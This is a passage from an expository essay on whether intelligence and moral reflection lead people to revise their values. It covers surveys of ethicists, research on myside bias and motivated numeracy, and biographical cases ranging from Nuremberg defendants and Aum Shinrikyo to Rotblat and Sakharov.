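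The contrast between opinion and conduct was greatest for meat.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat recently. They ate it about as often as other philosophers, who disapproved of it less.

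Most of these figures are based on professors' own reports. Ethicists might look worse than they are if they admit their lapses more readily than others, or better if they are more eager to appear consistent. Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore checked some answers against direct evidence. They sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students, and about 60% in each group replied. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), used library records instead of self-report. It found that recent ethics books of the kind borrowed mostly by professors and advanced students were about 50% more likely to be missing than other philosophy books. Nobody knows who took them, but the finding gives little reason to think that studying ethics makes people more honest.

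Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on the great majority of issues. The exception was meat, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less of it. These results rest on self-report, but together with the classroom studies they suggest that arguments about meat may be unusually influential, perhaps because the conclusion is simple and a person can act on it at the next meal.

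These surveys don't rule out an effect of moral reflection on conduct. People choose to become ethicists, and nobody knows how they would have behaved in another profession. Some may be drawn to the subject because they find it hard to be good. Other professors also think about right and wrong, so the surveys compare a great deal of reflection with an ordinary amount. Still, ethicists are able people who examine moral questions for a living, often for decades. If reflection reliably improved conduct, the surveys should show some sign of it on more than one issue. It's more plausible that many ethicists revise their judgments and go on living much as their colleagues do.

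### Reflecting alone and with others

The students who gave up some of their meat had discussed the question in a group, whereas most participants in the dilemma experiments thought alone. Some philosophers think this difference matters. Hilary Kornblith argues from psychological research that reflection seldom corrects our beliefs and often just makes us more confident in them. Replying to him in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, Ambardekar (2024) grants for the sake of argument that this is true of people who reflect alone, but denies that it has been shown for people who reason together.

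According to this argument, people thinking alone tend to end up where they began because they seldom disagree with themselves. In a group, they are more likely to hear objections and find them harder to ignore. Other people are also better than they are at finding the faults in their arguments. In one experiment that Ambardekar describes, researchers showed participants their own arguments as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who believed this rejected the argument. They had evidently been able to criticize it, but had not done so while they thought it was theirs.

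People solve some problems much better in groups than alone. Ambardekar cites a report that 83% of people working alone miss at least one of three CRT questions, while in groups of three or more nobody misses any. That result seems unlikely to hold for every group, but studies of a well-known logic puzzle also find large improvements. According to Ambardekar, groups sometimes reach a solution that none of their members had, so their success doesn't always depend on one member having already found the answer alone.

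People can recognize the correct answers to these problems once someone explains them, but most moral questions don't have answers like that, and it is less clear that discussion brings people closer to the truth about them. Ambardekar cites historical evidence. In Britain, decades of pamphlets, public meetings and parliamentary debates helped persuade people, including fierce opponents of abolition, that slavery was evil. In the United States, vigorous congressional debate about slavery did not prevent a civil war. Since both countries argued about slavery at length, argument alone can't explain why only Britain ended it by persuasion.

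Discussion also tends to push like-minded people towards more extreme views, and people who disagree very deeply may come to see their opponents as irrational or wicked and become less willing to change their minds. Ambardekar thinks groups reason best when their members differ moderately in their values and approach problems in different ways. The claim is only that people reason better together than alone under these conditions, which may still not be well enough overall.

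People are more likely to change their minds in a group, but it is also harder to tell whether their own evaluation caused the change. A student who gives up meat after a seminar may have found the argument sound, or may have noticed that her classmates approved of it. The same doubt applies to the Minnesota students who became less traditional at college.

The argument implies that intelligence only partly substitutes for other people when someone reasons alone. A clever person can think of more objections to her values than most people can, but she uses those same values to decide which objections to take seriously. If she has always assumed that animals don't matter, she may check every later step of her reasoning without questioning that assumption, which someone who disagrees with her would probably question first.

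## Can intelligence make people better at defending the values they already have?

A person who reasons alone may overlook an assumption because nobody challenges it, and may also protect it without realizing. Take a landlord who thinks, conveniently for him, that he owes nothing to tenants who fall behind on the rent. When a friend objects, he looks for a reply and stops at the first one that satisfies him. When the friend makes a good point, he searches it for a flaw. He was never going to change his mind, so his reasoning affects only how well he can defend his belief. A cleverer landlord would find better replies and might come away more confident. Entrenchment is this use of reasoning to defend and strengthen values one already has.

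If intelligence makes people's reasoning more one-sided, intelligent people should be less open than others to revising a value, whereas they should be about as open if it only fails to prevent one-sided reasoning. A study that finds equal bias at every level of ability is evidence only that intelligence fails to prevent bias.

### Reasons that come after the judgment

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually judge an act right or wrong by quick intuition and then look for reasons, mainly to persuade others. In his view, they feel impartial while defending a conclusion they have already reached. Haidt relied partly on the story of the brother and sister who sleep together. People who condemned the siblings often cited harms the story had ruled out, such as birth defects. When an interviewer pointed this out, many kept their verdict and admitted they couldn't explain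 it.

Critics reply that many of these people probably didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm. If so, they had a reason all along. An intuition can also come from earlier thought. Someone who worked out her objections to meat years ago may now recoil from a steak without thinking, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be the ones that changed her mind.

Arguments do sometimes persuade people, as they did the students who bought less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Haidt's theory allows for this, because it holds that people seldom reason themselves out of an intuition in private but change their minds more often in response to other people's arguments. But Paxton's experiment with an argument about the siblings did not replicate, and Stanley's participants rarely changed their decisions. Haidt is probably right about most cases, though not all.

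### Fairness to the other side

Myside bias is the tendency to favor one's own opinions when producing or judging evidence. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American participants that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read that a Ford Explorer posed the same danger and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51% of them thought Germany should go ahead. Participants above the median in intelligence were as biased as those below it.

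The same was true of opinions people already held. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Stanovich and West found this kind of bias on 15 questions, and it was no smaller among the more able participants on any of them.

Other experiments measured how well people argue. The psychologist Paul Klaczynski asked participants to criticize flawed studies, only some of which supported their opinions. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds, but they were just as inclined as others to be harsher on the studies they disliked. When David Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments on an issue, the more intelligent ones listed more, but most of the extra arguments supported their own side, as the lawyer comparison would predict. But Toplak and Stanovich later ran a similar task and found no correlation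 between people's ability and how much their lists favored their own side.

Intelligence does help when people know that they should set their opinions aside. In one logic task, people are told to assume that the premises are true and to judge whether "Cigarettes are good for the health" follows from "All things that are smoked are good for the health" and "Cigarettes are smoked." It does follow, although it is false. More intelligent people are better at making that assumption. Participants in experiments on myside bias get no such instruction, and people usually don't get one in ordinary life either.

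Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, which would weaken any correlation. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that several of the correlations were zero.

### Seeing bias in oneself

Research on the "bias blind spot" suggests that intelligence does not help people notice their own biases. In these studies, people read a description of a common bias and rate how prone to it they and the average person are. They usually rate themselves as less prone. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that this gap was larger among people with higher college admission scores and more reflective styles of thinking. Yet people with larger gaps were generally no less biased when the researchers tested them.

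Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, repeated the comparison in two experiments with 1,057 Americans and Canadians. They gave participants an ability test, whereas West and colleagues had used self-reported admission scores. People who scored higher again had larger blind spots, with a correlation of .20 in both experiments.

The more able participants may have had some reason to think they were less biased than others. In the second experiment, they were less prone to three of the six biases that Mandel and colleagues tested. But this did not explain their larger blind spots.

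It is also doubtful that the ratings measure self-deception. The descriptions state that people in general show the bias, so a participant who rates the average person as biased may only be accepting what she has just read, while remaining free to decide about herself. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the others they tested. An earlier study, by Scopelliti and colleagues, found no link with verbal admission scores and a slight negative link with mathematics scores. So intelligence doesn't seem to remove the blind spot, but the evidence that it enlarges it is weak. If it does, intelligent people may see less need to re-examine their values because they think bias mostly affects others.

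### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that ability makes people more one-sided comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill and care in reasoning with numbers, and then asked them to interpret the results of an invented study. For some participants, the study tested a cream for skin rashes. For others, it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun problem:

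| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of the cities without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which two shortcuts give the wrong answer. Gun control looks harmful if you notice only that crime rose in far more of the cities with it than it fell in, or only that crime rose in more cities with gun control than without it. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that gun control reduced crime and sometimes that it increased crime.

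Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. On the skin cream version, more numerate people did better whatever the correct answer was, and politics made no difference. On the gun ban version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. When the data showed that the ban had increased crime, highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to answer correctly. Among liberal Democrats, the advantage of high numeracy was 32 points when the data showed that the ban had reduced crime. When the correct answer went against their politics, the advantage shrank to 3 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

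Highly numerate people therefore disagreed more along party lines. They were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data favored their side than when it went against it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate partisans accepted the quick answer when they liked it and did the harder calculation only when they didn't. They argue that this can be rational for the individual. One person's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she may lose friends if her opinion differs from theirs.

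People may also scrutinize an unwelcome answer more closely because it surprises them, which is reasonable. Someone who has long believed that gun bans work will be surprised by data that suggest the opposite. Numerate people may therefore be relying on what they already believe about the facts rather than protecting their standing in a group. Whether a ban reduces crime is also a factual question, so a participant could have misread the table and still have been willing to reconsider how much she values freedom or safety.

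### Later studies of motivated numeracy

The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the original study left the size of the effect quite uncertain. Later attempts to reproduce it have mostly failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication by an independent team, with Australian participants, along with six papers that reported failures and three that reported mixed results. It classes *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues) as a failure and *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed.

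Kahan and Peters had objected that some of these samples were small and unlike the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that this panel would meet the objection. They used the same numbers in the table and covered five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

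Participants were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, so they did reason in a one-sided way. But numeracy improved their accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not (the coefficients were .111 and .110). On gun control, the topic of the original study, the more numerate half were if anything less swayed by politics. It changed their accuracy by 2 points, compared with 19 for the less numerate half, though that gap could be due to chance. Taxation was the only topic on which the results resembled Kahan's, and those results could also be due to chance.

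A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, found that more numerate people treated two invented studies more even-handedly. It could not settle whether numeracy changes how much people's attitudes sway them.

The study by Stagnaro and colleagues is the stronger test because it had twice as many participants as Kahan's and covered more than a single political topic. It counts against the idea that able people use their skill only when it suits them. More able participants were more likely than others to recognize an unwelcome result, although they were just as biased towards welcome ones.

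### Animosity towards political opponents

Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, in *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity*, studied feelings rather than reasoning. They used national surveys from 2012 and 2016 in which 9,035 Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test and rated their warmth towards groups such as feminists and Christian fundamentalists from 0 to 100. People with higher vocabulary scores were no warmer or colder towards groups in general, but there was often a larger gap between their ratings of their own side and the other side.

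People felt colder towards groups at the opposite end of the political spectrum than towards groups at their own end, and the table shows the difference in points. "Lower" and "higher" ability mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | Lower ability | Higher ability |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, 2012 | 12 | 38 |
| Liberals, 2016 | 30 | 51 |
| Conservatives, 2012 | 34 | 44 |
| Conservatives, 2016 | 34 | 33 |

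Among liberals, ability went with a much wider gap in both years. Among conservatives, it did so only in 2012, and less strongly.

The researchers analyzed a third dataset, from 3,498 Americans who had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). A journal had accepted their analysis plan before they saw the data. CRT scores were unrelated to political animosity. If intelligent people disliked their opponents more because they had thought up more arguments against them, one would expect people who do well on the CRT to dislike their opponents at least somewhat more too.

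Cassario and colleagues propose that more able people know more about politics. Someone who doesn't know which groups oppose her views can't dislike them for it. They had no data to test this, but it would explain why a vocabulary test, which depends on what people have learned, predicts animosity but the CRT doesn't. It would also mean the findings have little to do with entrenchment. An able liberal may be colder towards fundamentalists because she knows what they believe, without having used her intelligence to defend her own values.

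### Philosophers and the order of cases

In 2012 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas changed their judgments about as much as it changed anyone else's. In their study, philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged pairs of dilemmas in different orders. One pair was the two trolley cases, the diverted track and the footbridge. The order has no bearing on which act is wrong, and philosophers should be among the people best able to resist irrelevant influences on their moral judgment.

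Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. The order in which the philosophers had seen the earlier cases also affected which principles they endorsed, even though they had presumably met these principles many times before. Some of them seem to have judged the cases first, influenced by the order, and then chosen a principle to match.

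In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the cases. This didn't reduce the effects of order, even among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it. The experiments suggest that skill with moral arguments doesn't stop irrelevant factors from influencing the judgments people argue for. But training in philosophy isn't the same as intelligence, and the experiments didn't compare philosophers by ability.

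Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jonathan Ellis say that a person rationalizes when something that does little to justify a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads her to favor it and then biases how she looks for and weighs reasons. The landlord's rental income biases his thinking about tenants in this way. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that rationalization is probably widespread in philosophers' work. That would help explain why ethics professors mostly behave no better than their colleagues, though there are other possible reasons.

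### Has a defended value passed a test?

The evidence favors the more modest of the two possibilities, that people with more ability are about as one-sided as everyone else when nothing prompts them to set their opinions aside. The claim that ability makes people more one-sided rested largely on Kahan's experiment, and better data have not supported it. The correlations with the blind spot and with animosity are real, but both have plausible explanations that don't involve biased reasoning.

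Intelligent people could still be harder to argue out of their values. Klaczynski's more able participants were no more biased than the others, but they wrote better criticisms of studies, including those they disliked. If two people are equally determined to keep a value, the one who argues better will find more arguments for it. She would also be better at finding its faults if she looked for them, so the effect of her ability depends on what prompts her to use it.

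A person may defend a value at length without having evaluated it. One way to tell is to ask whether they would still hold it if their reasons turned out to be wrong. Suppose a landlord opposes leniency towards tenants in arrears, saying that it raises everyone else's rent, and then learns that it doesn't. If he softens his view, it depended at least partly on that argument. If he instead finds one new argument after another, he would probably have held the view whatever he learned, and he hasn't endorsed it by reflection in any useful sense.

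People who keep a value despite a strong argument against it aren't always rationalizing. Someone who hears a clever defense of slavery and can't immediately answer it should not start to favor slavery, because she has strong independent reasons to think it wrong and good grounds to suspect a mistake in the argument. A value that began as prejudice or convenience can also survive honest examination later. It is therefore hard to tell from a single exchange whether someone has examined a value, and harder if she is clever, because she can give good reasons for it whether or not she has examined it.

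## What do highly capable people with harmful or narrow ends show?

A biography can show more than a single conversation can about whether a clever person has examined a value, because it may cover decades of choices, private notebooks, and statements made when the person had nothing left to gain. People who argue about intelligence and goals, in humans or in AI, like to cite such cases, but they often group together lives that support quite different conclusions.

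An able official who carried out a cruel policy without ever asking whether it was right would show that ability doesn't guarantee reflection. That is compatible with the belief that reflection improves values. An official who thought hard about the same policy and decided it was right would be a bigger problem for that belief. A woman who devotes her life to chess may harm nobody, and her case shows only how narrow an able person's goals can be. When someone seems to have changed, we also need to ask whether a final goal changed or only a belief about how to reach it.

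### The Nuremberg IQ scores

In 1945 the Allies put the most senior surviving Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist who worked in the prison, gave 21 of the defendants a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, an IQ test that The Vintage News (2016) describes as one of the most widely used at the time. Their average score was 128, and twelve of them scored 128 or more. About 2.2% of people score that high, so a random group of 21 would probably include one such person or none.

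Famous Trials, a website on court cases, lists every defendant's score and sentence. Grouping the scores by verdict gives this table.

| Verdict | Men | Average IQ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | 3 | 136 | 130–143 |
| Prison | 7 | 128 | 120–138 |
| Death | 11 | 126 | 106–141 |

The men with higher IQs fared better at trial, if anything, but the differences are small and the groups tiny. The men sentenced to death average 129 without the two lowest scorers, the antisemitic publisher Julius Streicher (106) and the security chief Ernst Kaltenbrunner (113). Hjalmar Schacht, a former economics minister who had the highest score (143), is a poor example of a brilliant Nazi. He spent ten months of 1944 in a concentration camp on suspicion of plotting against Hitler, and the Nuremberg court acquitted him, though a German court later convicted him.

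The scores are not very precise. Gilbert was using an American test in translation, and an IQ compares a person with others of his age, so the older defendants' scores overstate how well they could reason. Rudolf Hess often claimed to have lost his memory. According to Dimsdale's *Anatomy of Malice* (2013), the testers, Gilbert and the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley, also had to judge whether the men were fit for trial, keep up their morale and advise the prosecution, while each pursued his own ambitions. But even if every score is 10 points too high, the average is still higher than the scores of about 88% of people.

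Gilbert found the Nuremberg defendants' high IQ scores unsurprising. In his *Nuremberg Diary* (1947), he remarked that people who succeed in any field, including crime, tend to be above average in intelligence, and that IQ has nothing to do with character. Running the German navy or the armaments industry would have been difficult for someone of low intelligence. The scores are good evidence that high ability doesn't prevent people from serving terrible ends, but the test did not measure whether the defendants had ever thought about those ends.

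### People who may not have asked

Some of the Nuremberg defendants more or less said that they hadn't rethought their values. General Alfred Jodl (IQ 127) said he had lived all his life by a soldier's duty to obey. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel (129), who signed orders for the killing of captured commandos, said that Hitler gave the orders and took the responsibility. Walther Funk, the economics minister (124), accepted gold from the SS, including the teeth of murdered prisoners, and told his staff not to ask questions about the shipments. He also said he should have resigned in 1938, when he saw how the Nazis robbed the Jews. So he had probably noticed that something was wrong and then avoided looking into it.

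But these men were on trial for their lives, and thoughtless obedience was their most useful defense. The same problem affects the most famous case, that of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt watched his trial in Jerusalem and concluded that he suffered from an "inability to think". Mieszkowski (2013), in *The Banality of Intellect*, notes that she found him unable to grasp anyone else's point of view. But the philosopher Bettina Stangneth later studied recordings that Eichmann had made with other Nazis in Argentina in the 1950s. Among friends, he spoke as a convinced antisemite, proud of what he had done. His dullness in Jerusalem was at least partly an act, so he is no longer a reliable example of someone who served a harmful end without thinking about it.

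Eichmann also took the minutes at the Wannsee Conference, where senior German officials met in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. According to Jasch and Kreutzmüller's *The Participants*, ten of the 15 participants had been to university and eight held doctorates, although a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than now. Eight had studied law, the usual training for a senior civil servant.

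The dates they joined the Nazi Party give some hint of their motives. Four joined in the 1920s, when membership offered few rewards, and three in 1931 or 1932, when the party was doing well in elections. Five joined after it had consolidated power, for reasons that Jasch and Kreutzmüller call opportunistic, and the party admitted the other three only after it lifted a ban on new members in 1937. So more than half joined when membership was already good for a career. Such men could have attended the conference without asking whether its purpose was right. But a man who joined for his career in 1933 may have become a believer by 1942. Reinhard Heydrich, who chaired the meeting, joined the SS after failing to establish himself elsewhere and became radical only once he was in it.

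The scientists in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, stopped questioning their values after they joined. In March 1995, members released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, led production of the gas. The five men who released it included a heart surgeon, Ikuo Hayashi, and three physics graduates. Many of them had given up good careers because science didn't answer their questions about how to live, so they had reflected more than most people. In the sect, they learned to treat doubts about their guru, Shoko Asahara, as spiritual weakness.

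The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, describes how Asahara taught that killing someone could be a kindness, because it might send the victim's soul to a better rebirth. A disciple who believed this could still want to save people while helping to poison them. His belief about means had changed, but his final goal may not have. When Hayashi later confessed and testified against Asahara, he no longer believed that the guru's orders saved anyone, but his final goal may again have stayed the same.

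### Engineers among violent extremists

Aum might suggest that technical training leaves people open to fanaticism. For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog collected biographies of nearly 500 members of violent Islamist groups. Of those who had been to university and whose subject was known, about 45% had studied engineering, far above the share of engineers among students in their home countries.

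Ability alone can't explain the pattern. Engineers were also common among violent right-wing extremists but rare on the violent left, which drew more of its graduates from the humanities and social sciences. If high ability simply led people to extremism, or kept them from it, their field of study shouldn't matter so much. Gambetta and Hertog suggest that engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers, and that some ideologies appeal to such people more than others. They also point to frustrated ambition, since many engineers in the Middle East could not find the work they had trained for. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers had better prospects, they were not overrepresented among extremists.

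A liking for clear answers is close to the opposite of actively open-minded thinking, so the explanation fits the distinction between ability and reflective disposition. It remains a conjecture, because nobody tested these men's personalities before they took up violence. Almost no engineers join violent groups.

### People who examined a harmful end and endorsed it

The leaders of the Reich Security Main Office (RSHA), which ran the secret police and organized much of the Holocaust, are a stronger case than the Nuremberg defendants. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 of them. About two thirds had attended university and nearly one third held doctorates, according to Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team's *The Evolution, Structure, & Membership of the RSHA*, a summary based largely on an article by Wildt. More than a fifth of the graduates had studied humanities such as history,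 literature or theology.

Many had been political activists as students, some of them in the Nazi student association when membership was still voluntary. Others gave up a good deal to join the SS, including Hans Ehlich and Erwin Weinmann, who left well-paid jobs as respected physicians. *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred*, a review of Wildt's book, describes these men as deliberately devoting their careers to an ideology they had chosen to believe in. Few seem to have changed their minds afterwards. *Knowing No Limits* (Arndt, 2007) reports Wildt's conclusion that they did not become democrats after the war, and merely lacked an institution that would let them act on their views. One of them, Hans Rössner, became publishing director of a leading German firm. He worked for years with Arendt, who never learned of his past, and tried to keep any mention of Jewishness out of the title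 of one of her books.

But choosing an ideology isn't quite the same as examining it. These men's circles treated skepticism and academic distance as weaknesses and judged ideas by their success in practice. Someone who thinks success makes an idea right has given up the standard he might have used to judge his goals. They may not all have believed the ideology, either. The historian Christian Ingrao studied 80 graduates who worked in the SS security service and concluded that they held their Nazi beliefs fervently. Mieszkowski finds that Ingrao's evidence only partly supports this. About half had been active in the party before they joined the SS, and the SS only ever investigated one of the 80 for doubtful opinions. That record would fit 80 sincere believers, or a mixture of believers and careerists who knew what to say.

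Otto Ohlendorf, an economist who had studied law, is a clearer case. He commanded a unit that murdered 90,000 people in the Soviet Union, and he admitted this calmly and precisely at Nuremberg. At his own trial in 1947, the prosecution asked why his men had killed children. Ohlendorf answered that the aim was permanent security, and that the children of murdered parents would grow up to be enemies. His reasoning was horribly consistent, but all of it was about means. He took for granted that the safety of the German people outweighed everyone else's lives, and he never questioned the false belief that Jewish civilians threatened it.

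Unlike most SS officers, the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the legal theorist Carl Schmitt had made careers of questioning basic assumptions. Both joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. Heidegger became rector of the University of Freiburg that spring and used the post to promote the new regime. He resigned after a year but stayed in the party until 1945. His private notebooks, published from 2014, contain antisemitic passages that he worked into his philosophy of history. He grew critical of the regime, mainly because he thought it had betrayed the German renewal he hoped for. He had come to see the Nazis as a poor means to that renewal, but it remained his goal. In 1953 he published an old lecture that included a phrase about the movement's "inner truth and greatness", though he could easily have cut it.

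Schmitt's record looks more like opportunism. In 1932 he argued that the constitution should not give its enemies an equal chance to win power, a principle that would have applied to the Nazis. He joined them a year later, and in 1934 he wrote an article defending Hitler's murder of political rivals. In 1936 an SS newspaper attacked him as a latecomer, and he lost his influence. But his private notebooks from the late 1940s, when he had no job to protect and nobody to impress, are full of antisemitism. He probably believed in this part of Nazism, whatever his reasons for joining.

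Theodore Kaczynski reflected more on the use of violence than any of the others. He entered Harvard at 16 and later taught mathematics at Berkeley, and a psychiatrist who examined him for the court in 1998 reported an IQ of 136. He resigned from Berkeley in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs. He read widely, and in 1995 newspapers published his 35,000-word essay, in which he argued that industrial technology destroys human freedom and that people should bring the system down.

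Kaczynski's journals are more revealing than the essay. In the early 1970s he planned to kill a scientist and found he couldn't go through with it. He believed society had indoctrinated him not to kill, and he set out to overcome that training. Stanovich's account of reflection allows for this kind of self-training. Kaczynski's case may even pass all four tests for reflective revision, since he examined an inhibition, rejected it, and acted accordingly for 17 years.

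It is unclear whether Kaczynski's reflection gave him a new goal or helped him act on an old grudge, though it led him toward violence in either case. The psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, which Kaczynski and some others disputed. If the diagnosis was correct, his conclusions may have owed more to illness than to reflection. He also wrote in his journal in 1971, long before the essay, that his motive was simply personal revenge. If that was his motive throughout, his final goal never changed, and his thinking removed an obstacle to it and later supplied a respectable justification.

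### Chess and mathematics

People cite Bobby Fischer and Paul Erdős as proof that a brilliant person can care about just one thing. Fischer became United States chess champion at 14 and world champion in 1972. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, wrote about 1,500 papers with some 500 collaborators, owned little more than would fit in a suitcase, and moved from one colleague's spare room to the next.

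People with narrow ends may still have thought about how they live. Erdős took amphetamines to keep working. In 1979 his friend Ron Graham bet him $500 that he couldn't stop for a month. Erdős won the bet, complained that he had got no mathematics done and had set the subject back a month, and started taking the drug again. One may disagree with his choice, but he had compared two ways of living, which many people with more varied lives never do, and preferred the one in which he did more mathematics.

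Fischer came to believe that memorized openings were ruining chess, so in 1996 he presented a version that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. He had also given a good deal of money to a church that predicted the end of the world, and he broke with it publicly after its prophecies failed. Yet he apparently could not question his antisemitism. It grew stronger over time, though his mother was Jewish, and on the radio he welcomed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

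Neither man wanted only one thing. Erdős gave most of his money away to students, colleagues and good causes. He was unusual in how far he ranked mathematics above everything else, and a person can reflect on such a ranking and keep it. A narrow life, like a clever defense of a value, is therefore weak evidence about whether a person has examined his goals.

### Two physicists who changed course

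Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American project to build the atomic bomb in early 1944. He disliked the idea of such a weapon, but he feared that Germany would build one first and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. He spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

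Reflection changed Rotblat's conduct, but his values seem to have stayed the same. He wanted to prevent the Nazis from using an atomic bomb, and building an Allied one no longer served that purpose once there was no Nazi bomb to fear. He gave this account in a 1985 essay, four decades later, so he may have made his reasons sound neater than they were. Still, his conduct at the time fits them. He gave up interesting work among friends and drew suspicion that he was a spy.

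Rotblat's colleagues were at least as able, and many of them knew what he knew. According to Rotblat, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. Some had doubts but did less about them than he did. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that urged the president to consider the moral side before using the bomb. Nobody picked the project's scientists for how they would act on their consciences, so they form a rough natural sample, and almost all of them carried on.

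Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, changed more slowly and probably more deeply. In the early 1950s he believed that the world would be safer if both superpowers had such weapons. When Stalin died in 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife praising him as a great and humane man, a letter that later embarrassed him. After a successful test in 1955, he proposed a toast to the hope that their bombs would never explode over cities. A marshal answered with a crude joke, meaning that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others. In 1958 Sakharov published an estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people through its fallout. He pressed the government to stop testing, mostly without success. In 1968 he wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West, and lost his secret work because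 of it. He later defended political prisoners, and from 1980 the state confined him to Gorky for nearly seven years.

Much of this was a change in beliefs. Sakharov learned what fallout does and what his government was like. He never entirely repudiated his work on the bomb, because he still thought a balance of power had helped prevent war. But he went from loyally serving the Soviet state to putting the rights of individual strangers above loyalty to it, and he suffered greatly as a result. In Schwartz's terms, he seems to have come to value universalism above conformity and security. He may, though, have cared about people all along and merely trusted the state to look after them. The letters and memoirs aren't enough to tell which is right. Still, of the people in this section, he comes closest to having revised a value for the better.

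### Why famous cases mislead

Biographies of very able people who did terrible things can't show how often such people give up harmful ends, because those who give them up before acting rarely get biographies. Of 1,000 very able people who each hold a harmful end, 950 might drop it after thinking about it, and ten of the other 50 might do something terrible. Biographers would write about those ten, but not about a man who considered joining a death squad and decided against it. A reader of the ten biographies would conclude that able people don't reconsider, although 95% of them did. If only 50 had dropped the end and ten of the remaining 950 had become notorious, the biographies would look the same.

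People who change dramatically for the better also attract biographers. Rotblat and Sakharov, for example, both won the Nobel Peace Prize. So we can't tell whether highly capable people more often pursue harmful ends or change for the better by counting the famous cases of each.

The choice of cases can mislead even within one trial. Dimsdale's book on the psychology of the Nazi leaders concentrates on Streicher, Göring, Hess and Robert Ley. Mosaic's *Putting the Third Reich on the Couch* (2016) quotes the critic David Mikics, who objects that these seem to be the four most abnormal defendants and that most of the others behaved in court like ordinary liars. Ley killed himself before the trial and has no score on the list. The other three average 121, so a reader who knew only these men would underestimate the Nazi leadership's average IQ by 7 points.

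The figures on doctorates involve another kind of selection. German ministries recruited lawyers, the SS security service wanted educated men, and Ingrao studied only graduates. A list of the people who joined the RSHA therefore can't show whether education made people more or less likely to organize a genocide. That would require comparing the share of all German graduates who joined with the share of similar people without degrees who did.

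### Intelligence and crime in whole populations

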